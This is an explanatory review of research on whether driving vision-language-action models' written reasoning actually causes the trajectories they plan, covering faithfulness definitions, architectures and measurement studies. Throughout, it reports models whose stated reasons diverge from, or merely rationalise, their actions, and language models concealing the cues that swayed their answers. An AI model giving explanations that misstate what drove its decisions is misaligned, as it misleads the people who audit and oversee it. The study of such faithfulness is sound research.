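# Whether the written reasoning of driving models explains the trajectories they plan

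## What would make a driving model's reasoning a faithful explanation?

A driving vision-language-action model (driving VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and text as input and outputs text and a planned path for a car. If someone is stepping onto a crossing, the model might first write "slow down for the pedestrian" and then list future positions, spaced closer and closer together, that bring the car to a stop before the crossing. The sentence is a chain of thought, which is text that a model generates before its answer or action. The list of positions is the trajectory.

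Developers offer the written reasoning as an explanation of the planned trajectory. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a family of driving VLAs called Alpamayo. Its reference page on the family, *LLM Info* (2026), presents the text as a causal account of why the model chose a manoeuvre, one that makes driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". This use of the text assumes what *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes as a double promise. When the text gives a pedestrian as the reason for slowing down, the promise is that this stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing down. Either claim can be false even if the sentence reads well. For example, the car may already have been braking for a red light,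 and the model may simply have continued the motion.

### What goes in, what comes out, and how developers score it

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes the Alpamayo models as the common testbed for research on whether driving reasoning is faithful. By default, the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 takes in four frames from each of four cameras, covering the last 0.4 seconds. NVIDIA also lists as inputs sixteen recent positions of the ego vehicle (the car the model drives) and text such as a navigation instruction. The model then writes a short piece of reasoning, which NVIDIA calls the Chain of Causation, and produces a trajectory of 64 waypoints. Each waypoint gives the car's planned position and heading at a tenth-of-a-second interval, so the trajectory reaches 6.4 seconds ahead.

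The reasoning has a fairly rigid form. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced the first model of the family, defined a closed list of driving decisions. Annotators labeled each training clip with at most one decision about speed and one about steering, along with the things in the scene that motivated each decision. Slowing for a pedestrian counts as "yield", which is a separate decision from following a lead vehicle or stopping at a red light.

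Some of the inputs can predict the path without the cameras. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) groups the car's current state, recent motion and navigation goal as driving priors. If a car is travelling at 12 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second, simple extrapolation predicts that it will stop after six seconds and 36 metres. That may be a very good forecast of what the human driver did, even though it uses no information about pedestrians. The paper treats this as a risk of shortcut learning, where a model scores well by exploiting an easy regularity in its inputs instead of doing the reasoning its developers wanted.

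The usual score for a trajectory is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching waypoints of two paths. For waypoints w₁ … wₙ on one path and u₁ … uₙ on the other,

ADE = (‖w₁ − u₁‖ + ‖w₂ − u₂‖ + … + ‖wₙ − uₙ‖) / n.

Two paths that diverge steadily and end 4 metres apart have an ADE of about 2 metres. Developers use ADE to measure a model's accuracy by comparing its path with the one a human driver took. Researchers who study faithfulness use it to compare two paths from the same model, before and after a change to its input or its text. For scale, NVIDIA reports an average ADE of 0.911 metres for the closest of six paths from Alpamayo 2 Super, the newest model in the family, on 1,434 difficult recorded samples.

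That result comes from open-loop testing, which scores predictions on recorded scenes. If the model plans a lane change, the car in the next lane still follows its recorded path. In closed-loop testing, a simulator carries out each planned action and renders what the cameras would show next, so the model's mistakes affect what happens next and can build on each other.

Training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce recorded human driving paired with written reasoning. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates several outputs for a scene, a reward function scores them, and training makes outputs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. NVIDIA's RL stage for Alpamayo-R1 rewards good trajectories, good reasoning, and reasoning-action consistency, which means that the trajectory matches the manoeuvre stated in the text.

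### Plausible, functional and faithful

People who praise a model's reasoning may mean that it is plausible or that it is faithful, a standard distinction that comes from work on language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces humans, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its decision. They illustrate the danger of confusing the two with a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will trust it when they shouldn't.

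Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. People's ratings therefore measure plausibility, which is a problem for driving research, where human or automated judges often grade the text. Because people lack this understanding of the model, they also cannot write correct labels of its inner reasoning for another model to learn from.

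To build their training set, Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, the path that the human driver went on to take and asked for the causal logic behind it. The resulting text is an onlooker's account of a human driver's choice. SFT on such text teaches a driving VLA to write what a sensible onlooker would write, which tends to make its reasoning plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss almost the same case, a text generator that learns from human-written explanations, and observe that its explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful. One difference that might matter is that a driving VLA writes the text before it produces the action, so the computation of the path can, at least in principle, use the text.

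*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) adds a further sense that applies to models that act. It calls reasoning functional if it improves the model's performance, and treats this as separate from faithfulness. For example, learning to write about pedestrians might improve the model's internal representation of them, and the planner might then use that representation and ignore the words. The car would drive better because of the reasoning, but the reasoning would still not explain any particular path. Reasoning can also be faithful and make the driving worse, as when a model mistakenly writes that a shadow is an obstacle and brakes because of what it wrote.

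One example of faithful reasoning involves a fallen tree that blocks the lane. The model writes that the next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed, so it should change lanes. This explanation is faithful only if those justifications determine the manoeuvre. Without the tree, the car should go straight on.

### A formal condition, and how much it asks

Foutter and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let o be the observation (images and the car's own state), a the action (the trajectory), and z₁, z₂, z₃ the steps of the written reasoning. In their planner z₁ describes the scene, z₂ justifies a move, and z₃ names it with a pair of labels such as "yield" and "lane keeping". Any model that writes first and acts afterwards generates its output with probability

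π(a, z | o) = π(z₁ | o) · π(z₂ | z₁, o) · π(z₃ | z₁, z₂, o) · π(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o).

This much is bookkeeping, true of every such model whether or not its text matters. The observation o appears in every factor, including the last, so the trajectory may draw on the images directly and give the words no weight. A faithful policy, on their account, has a much sparser structure:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃).

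Here the model uses the observation only to write the scene description. Each later step depends only on the text from the step before it.

A probability formula fitted to observed outputs cannot establish what causes what, so the definition itself uses an intervention: change one step, hold the rest fixed, and see what follows. Write do(z₃ = z₃′) for overwriting the model's chosen labels with different ones. The policy is mechanistically faithful if, for the last step,

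p(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃′),

with a matching condition for earlier steps, where the later text is regenerated from the edited step before the action follows. In the example that Foutter and colleagues give, overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must produce a right-turning trajectory. No residual channel may let the observation bring back the lane-keeping path that it originally implied.

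They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and it is even stronger than it looks for a planner that also receives the images. Their vocabulary has eight labels for speed and twelve for steering, so z₃ can take at most 96 values, from which the planner has to produce 24 waypoints over six seconds. The pair "yield, lane keeping" contains neither the distance to the crossing nor the speed of the car. If the path could depend only on that pair, the planner would have to produce the same spread of possible paths for a pedestrian 10 metres ahead as for one 40 metres ahead, which would be unsafe. Longer text that included distances and speeds would reduce the problem, but it would have to describe nearly everything the planner needs from the cameras.

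So a driving VLA can fail the strict condition without being deceptive. Alpamayo-R1 does not enforce the condition, by design, because NVIDIA arranges images, past motion, reasoning and trajectory in one sequence, in which each part depends on all the parts before it. It would be more reasonable for the written reasoning to determine whether the car yields, and for the images to determine where it stops and how hard it brakes.

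That suggests a weaker requirement, roughly the one that Manalu and colleagues test. They keep the images, motion history and instructions fixed, replace the model's sentence with one that means something different, and check whether the model's new trajectory changes in the way the new sentence implies. If the sentence has the car speeding up, the path should get longer, and a small sideways shift does not count as following the text. Because a network may react to any unfamiliar string of words, they also feed the model a paraphrase of its original sentence and subtract the shift that the paraphrase causes.

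### A car that agrees with its text and ignores it

A toy example shows why it is necessary to intervene. Suppose a car brakes whenever 0.9v + 0.1t exceeds 0.5, where v is 1 if the cameras show a pedestrian and t is 1 if the text mentions one, and both are 0 otherwise. Suppose the text always matches the scene, so t equals v. With a pedestrian present, the sum is 1.0 and the car brakes. On an empty street, the sum is 0 and it drives on. Text and action always agree, so a reviewer would find no mismatch even in a million logged drives.

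Rewriting the text never changes whether the car brakes. If we delete the sentence while a pedestrian is in view, the sum is 0.9 and the car still brakes. If we insert "slow down for the pedestrian" when the street is empty, the sum is 0.1 and the car still drives on.

Other cars would leave exactly the same logs. The table below changes only the weights and keeps the threshold at 0.5.

| Braking rule | Pedestrian in view, text mentions one | Pedestrian in view, text edited to omit it | Street empty, text edited to mention one |
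|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9v + 0.1t | brakes | brakes | drives on |
| 0.3v + 0.3t | brakes | drives on | drives on |
| 0.1v + 0.9t | brakes | drives on | brakes |

The three cars behave identically as long as nobody edits anything. The car with equal weights brakes only if it sees the pedestrian and its text mentions them, so the text is one cause of the braking. This car meets the weaker demand when the edit removes the pedestrian from the text, but not when the edit adds one. Only the car in the last row meets the strict condition, because its images never affect the decision once the text is fixed. That car would also hit a pedestrian its text left out, so an explanation can be faithful, and therefore informative about the decision, even when the decision is unsafe.

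Foutter and colleagues prove that if a policy is mechanistically faithful, a perfect judge will find its scene, reasoning and action consistent with one another. The converse does not hold, because a policy can write consistent text but compute its action without using it. Consistency checks can therefore show that reasoning is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful. They still train a critic on such checks because the interventional condition is impractical to optimise directly.

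The toy car either brakes or does not, whereas a real planned path can move by a few centimetres, so the text can have a very small effect. If the weighted sum set the braking force directly, deleting the sentence in the first car would lower the force from 1.0 to 0.9. A sensitive enough measurement would detect that change, but such a small effect would be a poor reason to call the sentence an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between tasks and between regions of the input. That seems right for driving, and it means that the size of an effect and the scenes in which it appears matter more than whether there is one.

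### The tests that came first

Researchers developed most of these methods on language models that answer questions. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues planted biasing cues in prompts and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that reordering the answer options could cut accuracy by up to 36%, yet the models never mentioned the order in their explanations and rationalised whichever answer they had picked. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with rows of dots. They compared answers from shortened and complete reasoning, and found that the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on some school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.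 They also noted that reasoning which comes before an answer need not be its cause, which also applies to driving models. In 2025 Chen and colleagues planted cues again, this time for newer models trained to reason at length. Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that these models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

Turpin's and Chen's experiments test whether the text discloses an influence on the answer, while Lanham's test whether the answer depends on the text. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) draws that distinction and measures dependence more cleanly. In its task, models track four lettered boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each one. Since every correct arrangement is known, Xin could replace one written step with a wrong but valid arrangement and compute exactly what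 a model that relied on it would answer. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered step 16–18% of the time, compared with 97–100% for the 14-billion-parameter models. Lanham and colleagues had seen the opposite trend on most of their tasks, with larger models depending less on what they wrote.

The most likely reason for the difference is that Xin's models needed the text to solve the problems. Without the written steps, even the capable models did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. A driving VLA, however, normally still has the images, the current speed and the last second or so of motion as inputs when it computes the path, and these may be all it needs if the car is already braking.

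## By what route can the reasoning reach the trajectory?

The way developers connect the text to the planner partly determines how easily a driving model can rely on its other inputs instead. Some models write the path immediately after the reasoning, in the same sequence, while others have a planner that never receives any words.

Most of these connections rely on attention. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, splits its input into tokens, which may be pieces of words, patches of an image or special symbols. In each layer it holds one vector per token. From that vector it computes a key and a value, which later positions can use, and a query, which it compares with the keys at earlier positions. Position i then receives the weighted sum

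αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ,

where vⱼ is the value at position j, and the weight αᵢⱼ grows with the match between query i and key j. To "read" a word, in this sense, is to give some weight to the position where the word stands. Nothing in the arithmetic requires that weight to be large, so a connection from the text to the path makes influence possible without guaranteeing it.

### Action tokens after the text

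*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasoning the most direct route to the trajectory. Its vision-language model, which has 3 billion parameters, takes in four frames from each of three cameras, a navigation instruction, and the car's speed, acceleration and past actions. The model writes its reasoning and then continues, in the same sequence, with ten action tokens. Each token stands for half a second of movement, which the model picks from a codebook of 2,048 short movements derived from recorded driving. Together, the ten movements make a five-second path. Replacing a real path with its nearest codebook entries shifts it by less than 2 centimetres on average, so the limited vocabulary still leaves the text plenty of scope to influence the path.

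When the model picks an action token, it can use the reasoning, the images, the instruction, the car's state and any earlier action tokens. All of these inputs except the reasoning can affect the trajectory without passing through the written text. For example, once the model has chosen two tokens of hard braking, it can continue braking based on those tokens alone.

AutoVLA is also trained to plan without reasoning. Some of its training examples contain full reasoning before the path, while others contain only a fixed phrase stating that none is needed. Zhou and colleagues call these slow and fast thinking. The slow mode took 10.5 seconds per plan on average and the fast mode about one second, so they added an RL stage that penalises long reasoning. The same weights have therefore learned to get from images and speed to a path without written reasoning, though this doesn't show that AutoVLA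 ignores its reasoning when it writes some.

Zhou and colleagues generated the reasoning examples with a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and gave it the driver's actual manoeuvre as a hint. Human checkers judged whether 3,000 sampled explanations identified the right objects, causes and decision, and accepted 88.8% of them. This tested whether the explanations were plausible.

### A separate decoder that reads the cache

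NVIDIA's Alpamayo models use two networks. In *Alpamayo-R1*, a language model called Cosmos-Reason processes the images and the car's past motion and writes the reasoning. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory.

The expert gets its information from the KV cache, which holds the keys and values the language model has already computed for every token. In Alpamayo 1.5, each layer of the expert attends to its own tokens and to the full cache of the matching layer in the language model (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026, *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*). Both networks have 36 layers in Alpamayo-R1, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

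The full cache also covers the images and the motion history. At NVIDIA's example image size, each image takes 160 tokens, so sixteen images take 2,560, while a one-sentence explanation might take twenty or thirty. The expert can still give the explanation's few tokens a lot of weight, but it could also plan well from the rest of the cache.

The expert's output is a list of 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair contains an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which says how tightly the car turns (a curvature of 0.02 per metre means a circle with a radius of 50 metres). Simple equations of motion turn these controls into waypoints. For speed v and heading θ, they are

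vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + 0.1aᵢ,

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + 0.1κᵢvᵢ + 0.005κᵢaᵢ,

and the position follows from the speed and heading at the two ends of each step.

This creates a bypass outside both networks, because the equations have to start from the car's current speed. If the expert outputs only zeros, a car travelling at 12 metres per second gets a straight path 76.8 metres long. The text only has to explain departures from that path, so a test that scores the whole path will also credit the model for the part due to the car's existing motion.

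To produce the controls, the expert uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps, consulting the cache at each one:

controls ← controls + 0.1 · expert(controls, cache).

Different random numbers can lead to different paths for the same scene and text. Anyone who edits the text and compares the paths therefore has to keep the random numbers fixed, as *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does in its frame-by-frame comparisons.

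During training, NVIDIA also teaches the language model itself to write the trajectory after the reasoning, as 128 discrete tokens (two for each waypoint). This puts words and actions in one sequence, as in AutoVLA, and NVIDIA lists convenience for RL among its reasons. But the finished model takes its path from the expert instead of those tokens, so even if the reasoning closely fits the language model's trajectory tokens, it might not fit the path that the car follows.

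### What the planner receives at the position of a word

The expert receives a set of vectors at the position of each word, rather than the text that the reviewer reads. Those vectors also contain information from the images.

Suppose Alpamayo writes "yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" in two scenes, one with the pedestrian 10 metres away and one with the pedestrian 40 metres away. In the first layer of the language model, the key and value at "pedestrian" depend only on the word and its place in the sequence. From the second layer on, they also contain information that attention has mixed in from the images and the motion history. The expert can therefore receive different vectors at "pedestrian" in the two scenes, even though the reviewer reads the same sentence in both.

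This mixing helps the planner, which needs the distance, but makes the words less useful as an explanation. When the language model makes an error on its 128 trajectory tokens, the correction also adjusts the vectors at earlier positions, including those of the words. Training therefore encourages the model to store anything there that helps predict the path, whether or not the words express it. Errors by the expert don't have this effect, because NVIDIA blocks them from adjusting the language model. The action tokens in AutoVLA also read mixed vectors, so the problem is not limited to models with a separate decoder.

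Kim and colleagues provide some evidence about what the network does at these positions, although their aim was to make Alpamayo 1.5 smaller. They took two kinds of internal unit, attention heads and the channels of the layers between them, and estimated how much removing each unit would worsen the prediction of the next word of the reasoning and how much it would worsen the trajectory. They based these estimates on how fast the error would change if the unit's output were scaled down slightly. They averaged the results over 100 driving clips and ranked the units within each layer.

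The two rankings largely agreed through layer 21 and diverged in the later layers. When Kim and colleagues counted only the contributions at the positions of the generated reasoning, agreement was low across much of the network. So even at the same words, the units that matter for continuing the sentence often differ from those that matter for the trajectory. Removing units that matter little for the words can therefore leave the written reasoning intact while making the trajectory worse.

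The method estimates the effect of a small change in each unit but does not identify what information the unit carries. Some units that matter for the path may carry the meaning of the sentence in a form that isn't needed for writing the next word. I would infer from these rankings only that the text is an incomplete record of what the planner receives, not that the planner ignores the text.

Mixed vectors also make experiments on the text harder to interpret. When Nguyen and colleagues replace a sentence, they run the language model over the new words, so the cache is the same as if the model had written them itself. The vectors at the new words therefore still draw on the same images. If someone inserts "the road is clear" while a pedestrian is in view, the vectors at those words may still contain information about the pedestrian. If the path then hardly changes, the expert may have given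 the words little weight, or it may have detected the pedestrian from those same vectors.

### Where Alpamayo's explanations come from

NVIDIA built the Chain of Causation dataset because it was unhappy with existing collections of driving explanations. Some explanations were vague ("be cautious"), some cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and some gave causes that had not yet happened, because the labeler had seen the whole clip.

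The remedy was to divide the clip at a moment of decision. If the car brakes for a pedestrian, that moment is about half a second before the braking begins. Human annotators first look at the two seconds up to that moment and list what might matter for the decision. Then they watch the next six seconds, pick the first decision the driver made, and write an explanation using only causes from their list, plus any route or traffic rule that applies. They should prefer the immediate cause. For example, if a car stops in a queue, the cause is the vehicle in front, even if there is a red light further ahead.

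People produced or verified only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, software finds moments when the car's motion changes, and models such as GPT-5 write the labels. These labeling models identify possible causes from the two-second history, but they determine the decision using the later video and the path the car took. NVIDIA reports a total of 3 million explanations for the first two Alpamayo models and about 3.7 million for the newest large one.

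To check the quality, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The structured explanations scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. Using GPT-5 as both labeler and judge is a little awkward, but its verdicts agreed with those of human evaluators 92% of the time. The procedure establishes that a cause was visible before the decision and could plausibly explain it, but the explanations, like the labels of Song and colleagues, still come from an observer rather than the driver.

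NVIDIA intends the reasoning to support safety checks while the car is running, provide rationales that people can read, and improve training signals. *Alpamayo-R1* also argues that the stated decisions should "directly condition or control" the trajectory. The design conditions the trajectory on the text by giving the expert access to it. To control the trajectory, the text would have to determine something that the other inputs could not override, and nothing in the architecture ensures that.

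NVIDIA's reference page on the family goes further and suggests using the text to diagnose whether a failure came from perception, reasoning or action generation. This is not straightforward in Alpamayo, because the expert has access to the images as well as the text. If a correct sentence is followed by a bad path, the expert may have misused the sentence or relied on a faulty representation of the scene.

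### The current Alpamayo models

Alpamayo 1 Nano, which NVIDIA first called Alpamayo-R1, has the same architecture as its successor, Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. Nguyen and colleagues note that 1.5 has a stronger language model, more training data and additional RL. If the two models respond differently to their written reasoning, the cause could be any of those changes, but it can't be the route by which the reasoning reaches the trajectory, since both models share it.

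NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Super in May 2026 and released its weights on 4 August. It has 34 billion parameters, up from 10 billion, and nearly all the growth is in the language model. It can also process a view all around the car. An action expert still decodes the language model's internal representation into 64 waypoints.

Alpamayo 2 Super can also output meta-actions, short labels such as "yield" or "change lanes", which NVIDIA suggests a conventional planner could take as input. If the planner followed them, the labels would have a much clearer role than the reasoning sentence has inside Alpamayo.

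All three models are meant for data centres, where developers can use them to train smaller ones for cars. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) covers models that fit within a vehicle's computing limits. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网, in *英伟达博客发声*, calls the new model Alpamayo 2 Edge and says it combines causal reasoning with diffusion-based actions. This is the same broad pairing as before, but the description fits several ways of connecting the two parts.

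### Planners further from the words

ORION, a driving VLA from 2025, has a narrower connection between the language and the trajectory. Its language model answers questions about the scene, the important objects and the right decision. It then processes the images and all of those answers together to produce a planning token, a single vector that goes to a separate planner. Manalu and colleagues point out that the planner receives this vector instead of the emitted text. The words can influence the trajectory only through the information the vector retains, and the vector also has to carry information from the images.

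Other planners may not depend on the explanation at all. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, warn of post-hoc rationalisation, where text looks like reasoning but a separate planner or action head produced the action. This can also happen without a separate planner if the model writes the trajectory before the explanation.

*OmniDrive* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) converts images from several cameras into tokens for a language model, which writes the path as coordinates inside an ordinary text answer. In the paper's example, the model is asked what the car should do next and why. It first gives the coordinates, then explains that this trajectory keeps the car in its lane and avoids obstacles. Since the model writes from left to right, the explanation cannot have influenced the coordinates that precede it. Answers to earlier questions in the same conversation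 could have, because they would be in the model's input when it wrote the path.

Training on language still seems to help OmniDrive plan. Wang and colleagues compared a version trained only to predict trajectories with one also trained on their questions and answers about dangerous objects and the consequences of alternative manoeuvres. When the models were given no information about the car's own state, the additional training reduced the collision rate from 3.22% to 1.90%. Foutter and colleagues distinguish this functional benefit from faithfulness. It can arise even though the explanation comes too late to affect the path.

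Adding the car's own state improved accuracy far more, reducing the same design's average error from 2.34 metres to 0.40 metres. Ego-MLP, a simple comparison network that plans from the car's state without any view of the road, had an average error of 0.35 metres. Driving priors alone were therefore enough for a very good score on these recorded scenes.

A model can feed text to its planner and still plan as if the text were not there. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) removed the reasoning from two driving VLAs while keeping the images and motion history, and the trajectories barely changed. It concludes that these models produce language in parallel with the trajectory. That goes slightly further than the experiment supports, because the result shows only that the planner could do without the text in those scenes. The planner could still be connected to the text but barely use it.

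The last design, latent reasoning, replaces the written reasoning before the action with vectors at special positions. Developers have a strong reason to want this, since generating the text takes 78.5% of the running time in the memory-swapping study of Alpamayo-R1. OneVL, a model in the survey by Tang and colleagues, uses four such positions for visual information and two for language. The planner may use these vectors heavily, but a reviewer can't read them unless another component translates them into words.

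| Design | What the planner reads | Paths that bypass the text |
|---|---|---|
| Action tokens after the text (AutoVLA) | The whole preceding sequence, including the reasoning | Images, navigation instruction, the car's state and earlier action tokens |
| Separate decoder with access to the KV cache (Alpamayo) | Keys and values for the images, motion history, prompt and reasoning | Cached images and motion history; image information in the vectors at the words; current speed in the equations of motion |
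| Planning token (ORION) | One vector computed from the images and the written answers | Image information in the same vector |
| Path written before its explanation (OmniDrive's planning answer) | Images, the question, any earlier answers and, in some versions, the car's state | The whole route, since the explanation comes after the path |
| Latent tokens (OneVL) | Vectors at special positions in place of written reasoning | The whole route, since the planner needs no written reasoning |

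## Does the text match the scene and the path the model plans?

None of these designs forces the planner to follow the text, so researchers must measure how often the trajectory agrees with it. The easiest way is to run the model normally and compare its text with the scene and the trajectory. A mismatch is evidence that the text does not explain the trajectory, but a match does not show that the planner used the text, as in the toy example of the braking cars.

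### What human annotators found in Alpamayo 1.5

For *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove through simulated copies of real scenes. Annotators first judged each text against the camera images, without using the trajectory. They called a text reliable if the facts it used to justify the manoeuvre were visible and correct, the manoeuvre was safe in that scene, and the facts gave a coherent reason for the manoeuvre.

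Fifty of the 150 texts failed. Of these, 43 relied on something that the images contradicted or did not support, seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and six were incoherent (some failed on two counts). In one case, the model wrote that it should keep its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. In another, it proposed nudging left, towards an oncoming car, to overtake.

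The texts were most reliable for routine driving. The annotators accepted 61 of 75 texts about keeping the lane and 40 of 52 about following another vehicle, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 10 about accelerating to overtake. Yu and colleagues connect the drop to what the model has to infer, such as how the lanes are laid out, where the route goes and whether a gap is available. The annotators accepted only 3 of 8 texts about yielding. Eight is too few for a meaningful rate, but yielding includes slowing for a pedestrian, where a wrong explanation could matter most.

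The annotators also checked whether the trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre. For 26 of the 100 reliable texts, the path contradicted the manoeuvre, left it out or departed from it substantially. A path that only slows down when the text calls for a full stop would count as inconsistent, for example. So 74 of the 150 outputs, just under half, had both a reliable text and a path that matched it. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so this share is not an estimate for ordinary driving.

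Strict faithfulness implies consistency, so the 26 mismatches are evidence against it. The 74 matches are harder to interpret because half of the 150 texts included a decision to keep the lane, which a planner that ignored the text would usually do anyway.

Yu and colleagues set the 50 unreliable texts aside because they wanted to use the text as a specification for automated monitors. Those texts may be more interesting for studying faithfulness. When the text gives the wrong lane for a vehicle, it would be useful to know whether the planned path matches the text or the actual road. Even a path that matched the text would not prove that the text influenced it, because the same perceptual error could have affected the planner directly.

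One person labeled most of the pairs, so the counts also depend heavily on that person's judgment. A second annotator independently labeled ten pairs and agreed on nine of the reliability labels and all ten of the consistency labels. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because two people who disagreed on a quarter of all pairs would still agree on ten in a row about 6% of the time. On a separate set of hazardous scenes, the annotators agreed on only 14 of 18 consistency labels.

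### Keyword scores for Alpamayo-R1

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) report worse figures for the older Alpamayo-R1. They ran the model three times on each of 100 recorded clips and scored the 300 outputs with software. Their main results are 42.5% reasoning fidelity and 48.3% reasoning-action consistency, but both numbers depend on some questionable scoring rules.

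The fidelity figure averages two quite different scores, 35.3% for the objects in the text and 49.6% for the stated action. To get the object score, the software searches the text for keywords and compares the results with labels of objects around the car. The score is

(objects mentioned and present) / (objects mentioned or relevant).

Suppose the car is following another vehicle, with a parked car in the next lane and a person on the pavement 12 metres to the side. "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" mentions one of three relevant objects, so it scores 33%, even though it may be a complete and correct explanation. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the model's training texts include only factors that motivate the decision. A well-trained model should therefore leave out the parked car and the person, and get a lower score for doing so.

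The same problem affects the 94 "missed pedestrians" the paper reports. Its rule counts pedestrians as relevant if they are within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, which could include someone the car has already passed. The model may have detected many of these pedestrians, but they may not have been relevant enough to mention.

Nguyen and colleagues placed single obstacles in a simulator and found that Alpamayo-R1 always mentioned a stopped car blocking its lane, but mentioned one in the next lane only 57% of the time at a distance of 10 to 20 metres. Leaving out a car in the next lane seems sensible. It is harder to excuse that, at the same distance, the model failed to mention a pedestrian in its own lane about a quarter of the time.

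Mayumu and colleagues score actions with fixed thresholds. If the text mentions stopping, the planned speed must fall below 0.5 metres per second by the end of the trajectory. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking steadily at 2 metres per second squared would still be moving at 2.2 metres per second after 6.4 seconds, so it would fail the test even though it was braking to a stop. This may account for some of the 37.9% of "stop" texts that failed. The paper attributes the failures to the decoder having no explicit mechanism for committing to a speed, which is hard to reconcile with an action expert that outputs an acceleration for every tenth of a second.

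The consistency figure of 48.3% is also hard to reconcile with the other results. The paper reports 78 mismatches in 300 outputs (26%), and consistency rates between 62% and 100% for the individual actions it lists. An average of 48.3% must include something else, perhaps low scores for texts in which the software recognised no action. Human annotators found the same share of mismatches in Alpamayo 1.5, but the models and methods differ too much to draw a conclusion from this.

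There is a deeper problem with the paper's formal account of faithfulness. For reasoning R, trajectory T and input X, it says that a perfectly faithful model satisfies

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The condition means that once we know the scene, reading the text tells us almost nothing more about the path. But a model that wrote random sentences and planned without them would satisfy it perfectly. Now take a model that could safely pass an obstacle on either side, chooses a side in its text and then follows that choice. Its text would reveal which path it takes, so it would fail the condition precisely because the words mattered.

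### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues ran a simpler check on direction, using scenes in which a model's text committed it to moving left or right. They recorded which side the trajectory's last waypoint was on. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. Alpamayo-1.5 and Alpamayo-R1 matched their text about as often as expected by chance, in 71 of 155 scenes and 59 of 121 scenes respectively.

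The same contrast appears in how far the endpoints moved. On the first dataset, AutoVLA's median endpoints for "left" and "right" texts were 7.06 metres apart, compared with 0.27 metres for Alpamayo-R1 and 0.01 metres for Alpamayo-1.5.

The test measures left and right from the car's initial position and heading, whereas a phrase like "nudge left" normally refers to the lane, so this result is weaker evidence against Alpamayo than it first appears. Yu and colleagues give an example in which Alpamayo 1.5 writes that it should nudge left because a trash bin is encroaching on its lane. The planned path ends 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, but the lane itself bends right. Relative to the lane's centre, the car moves from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, so it does nudge left, by 1.5 metres.

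It doesn't take much of a bend to cause this. On a gentle curve of radius R, a car that follows its lane for s metres moves sideways by approximately

s² / 2R.

A car travelling at 12 metres per second plans 76.8 metres ahead. Over that distance, a right-hand bend with a radius of 1,900 metres, which most drivers would call straight, moves the car about 1.55 metres to the right, enough to cancel the nudge in the example. An initial heading about one degree off the direction of the lane would produce an error of similar size. If the car nudges around an obstacle and returns to the middle of its lane before the plan ends, the last waypoint may not show the nudge.

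Full turns don't have this problem, because a 90-degree left turn with a radius of 15 metres leaves the car at least 15 metres to the left, which no ordinary bend could mask. AutoVLA's 7-metre gap suggests that many of its stated directions were turns or other large movements, while the lateral examples that Manalu and colleagues show for Alpamayo-1.5 are nudges around a truck and some barricades. Their counts do not separate nudges from turns, so the difference between the models may partly reflect different manoeuvres.

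AutoVLA also has the advantage of a navigation instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, both the reasoning and the action tokens can take the direction from it, so they can agree even if the actions don't follow the text.

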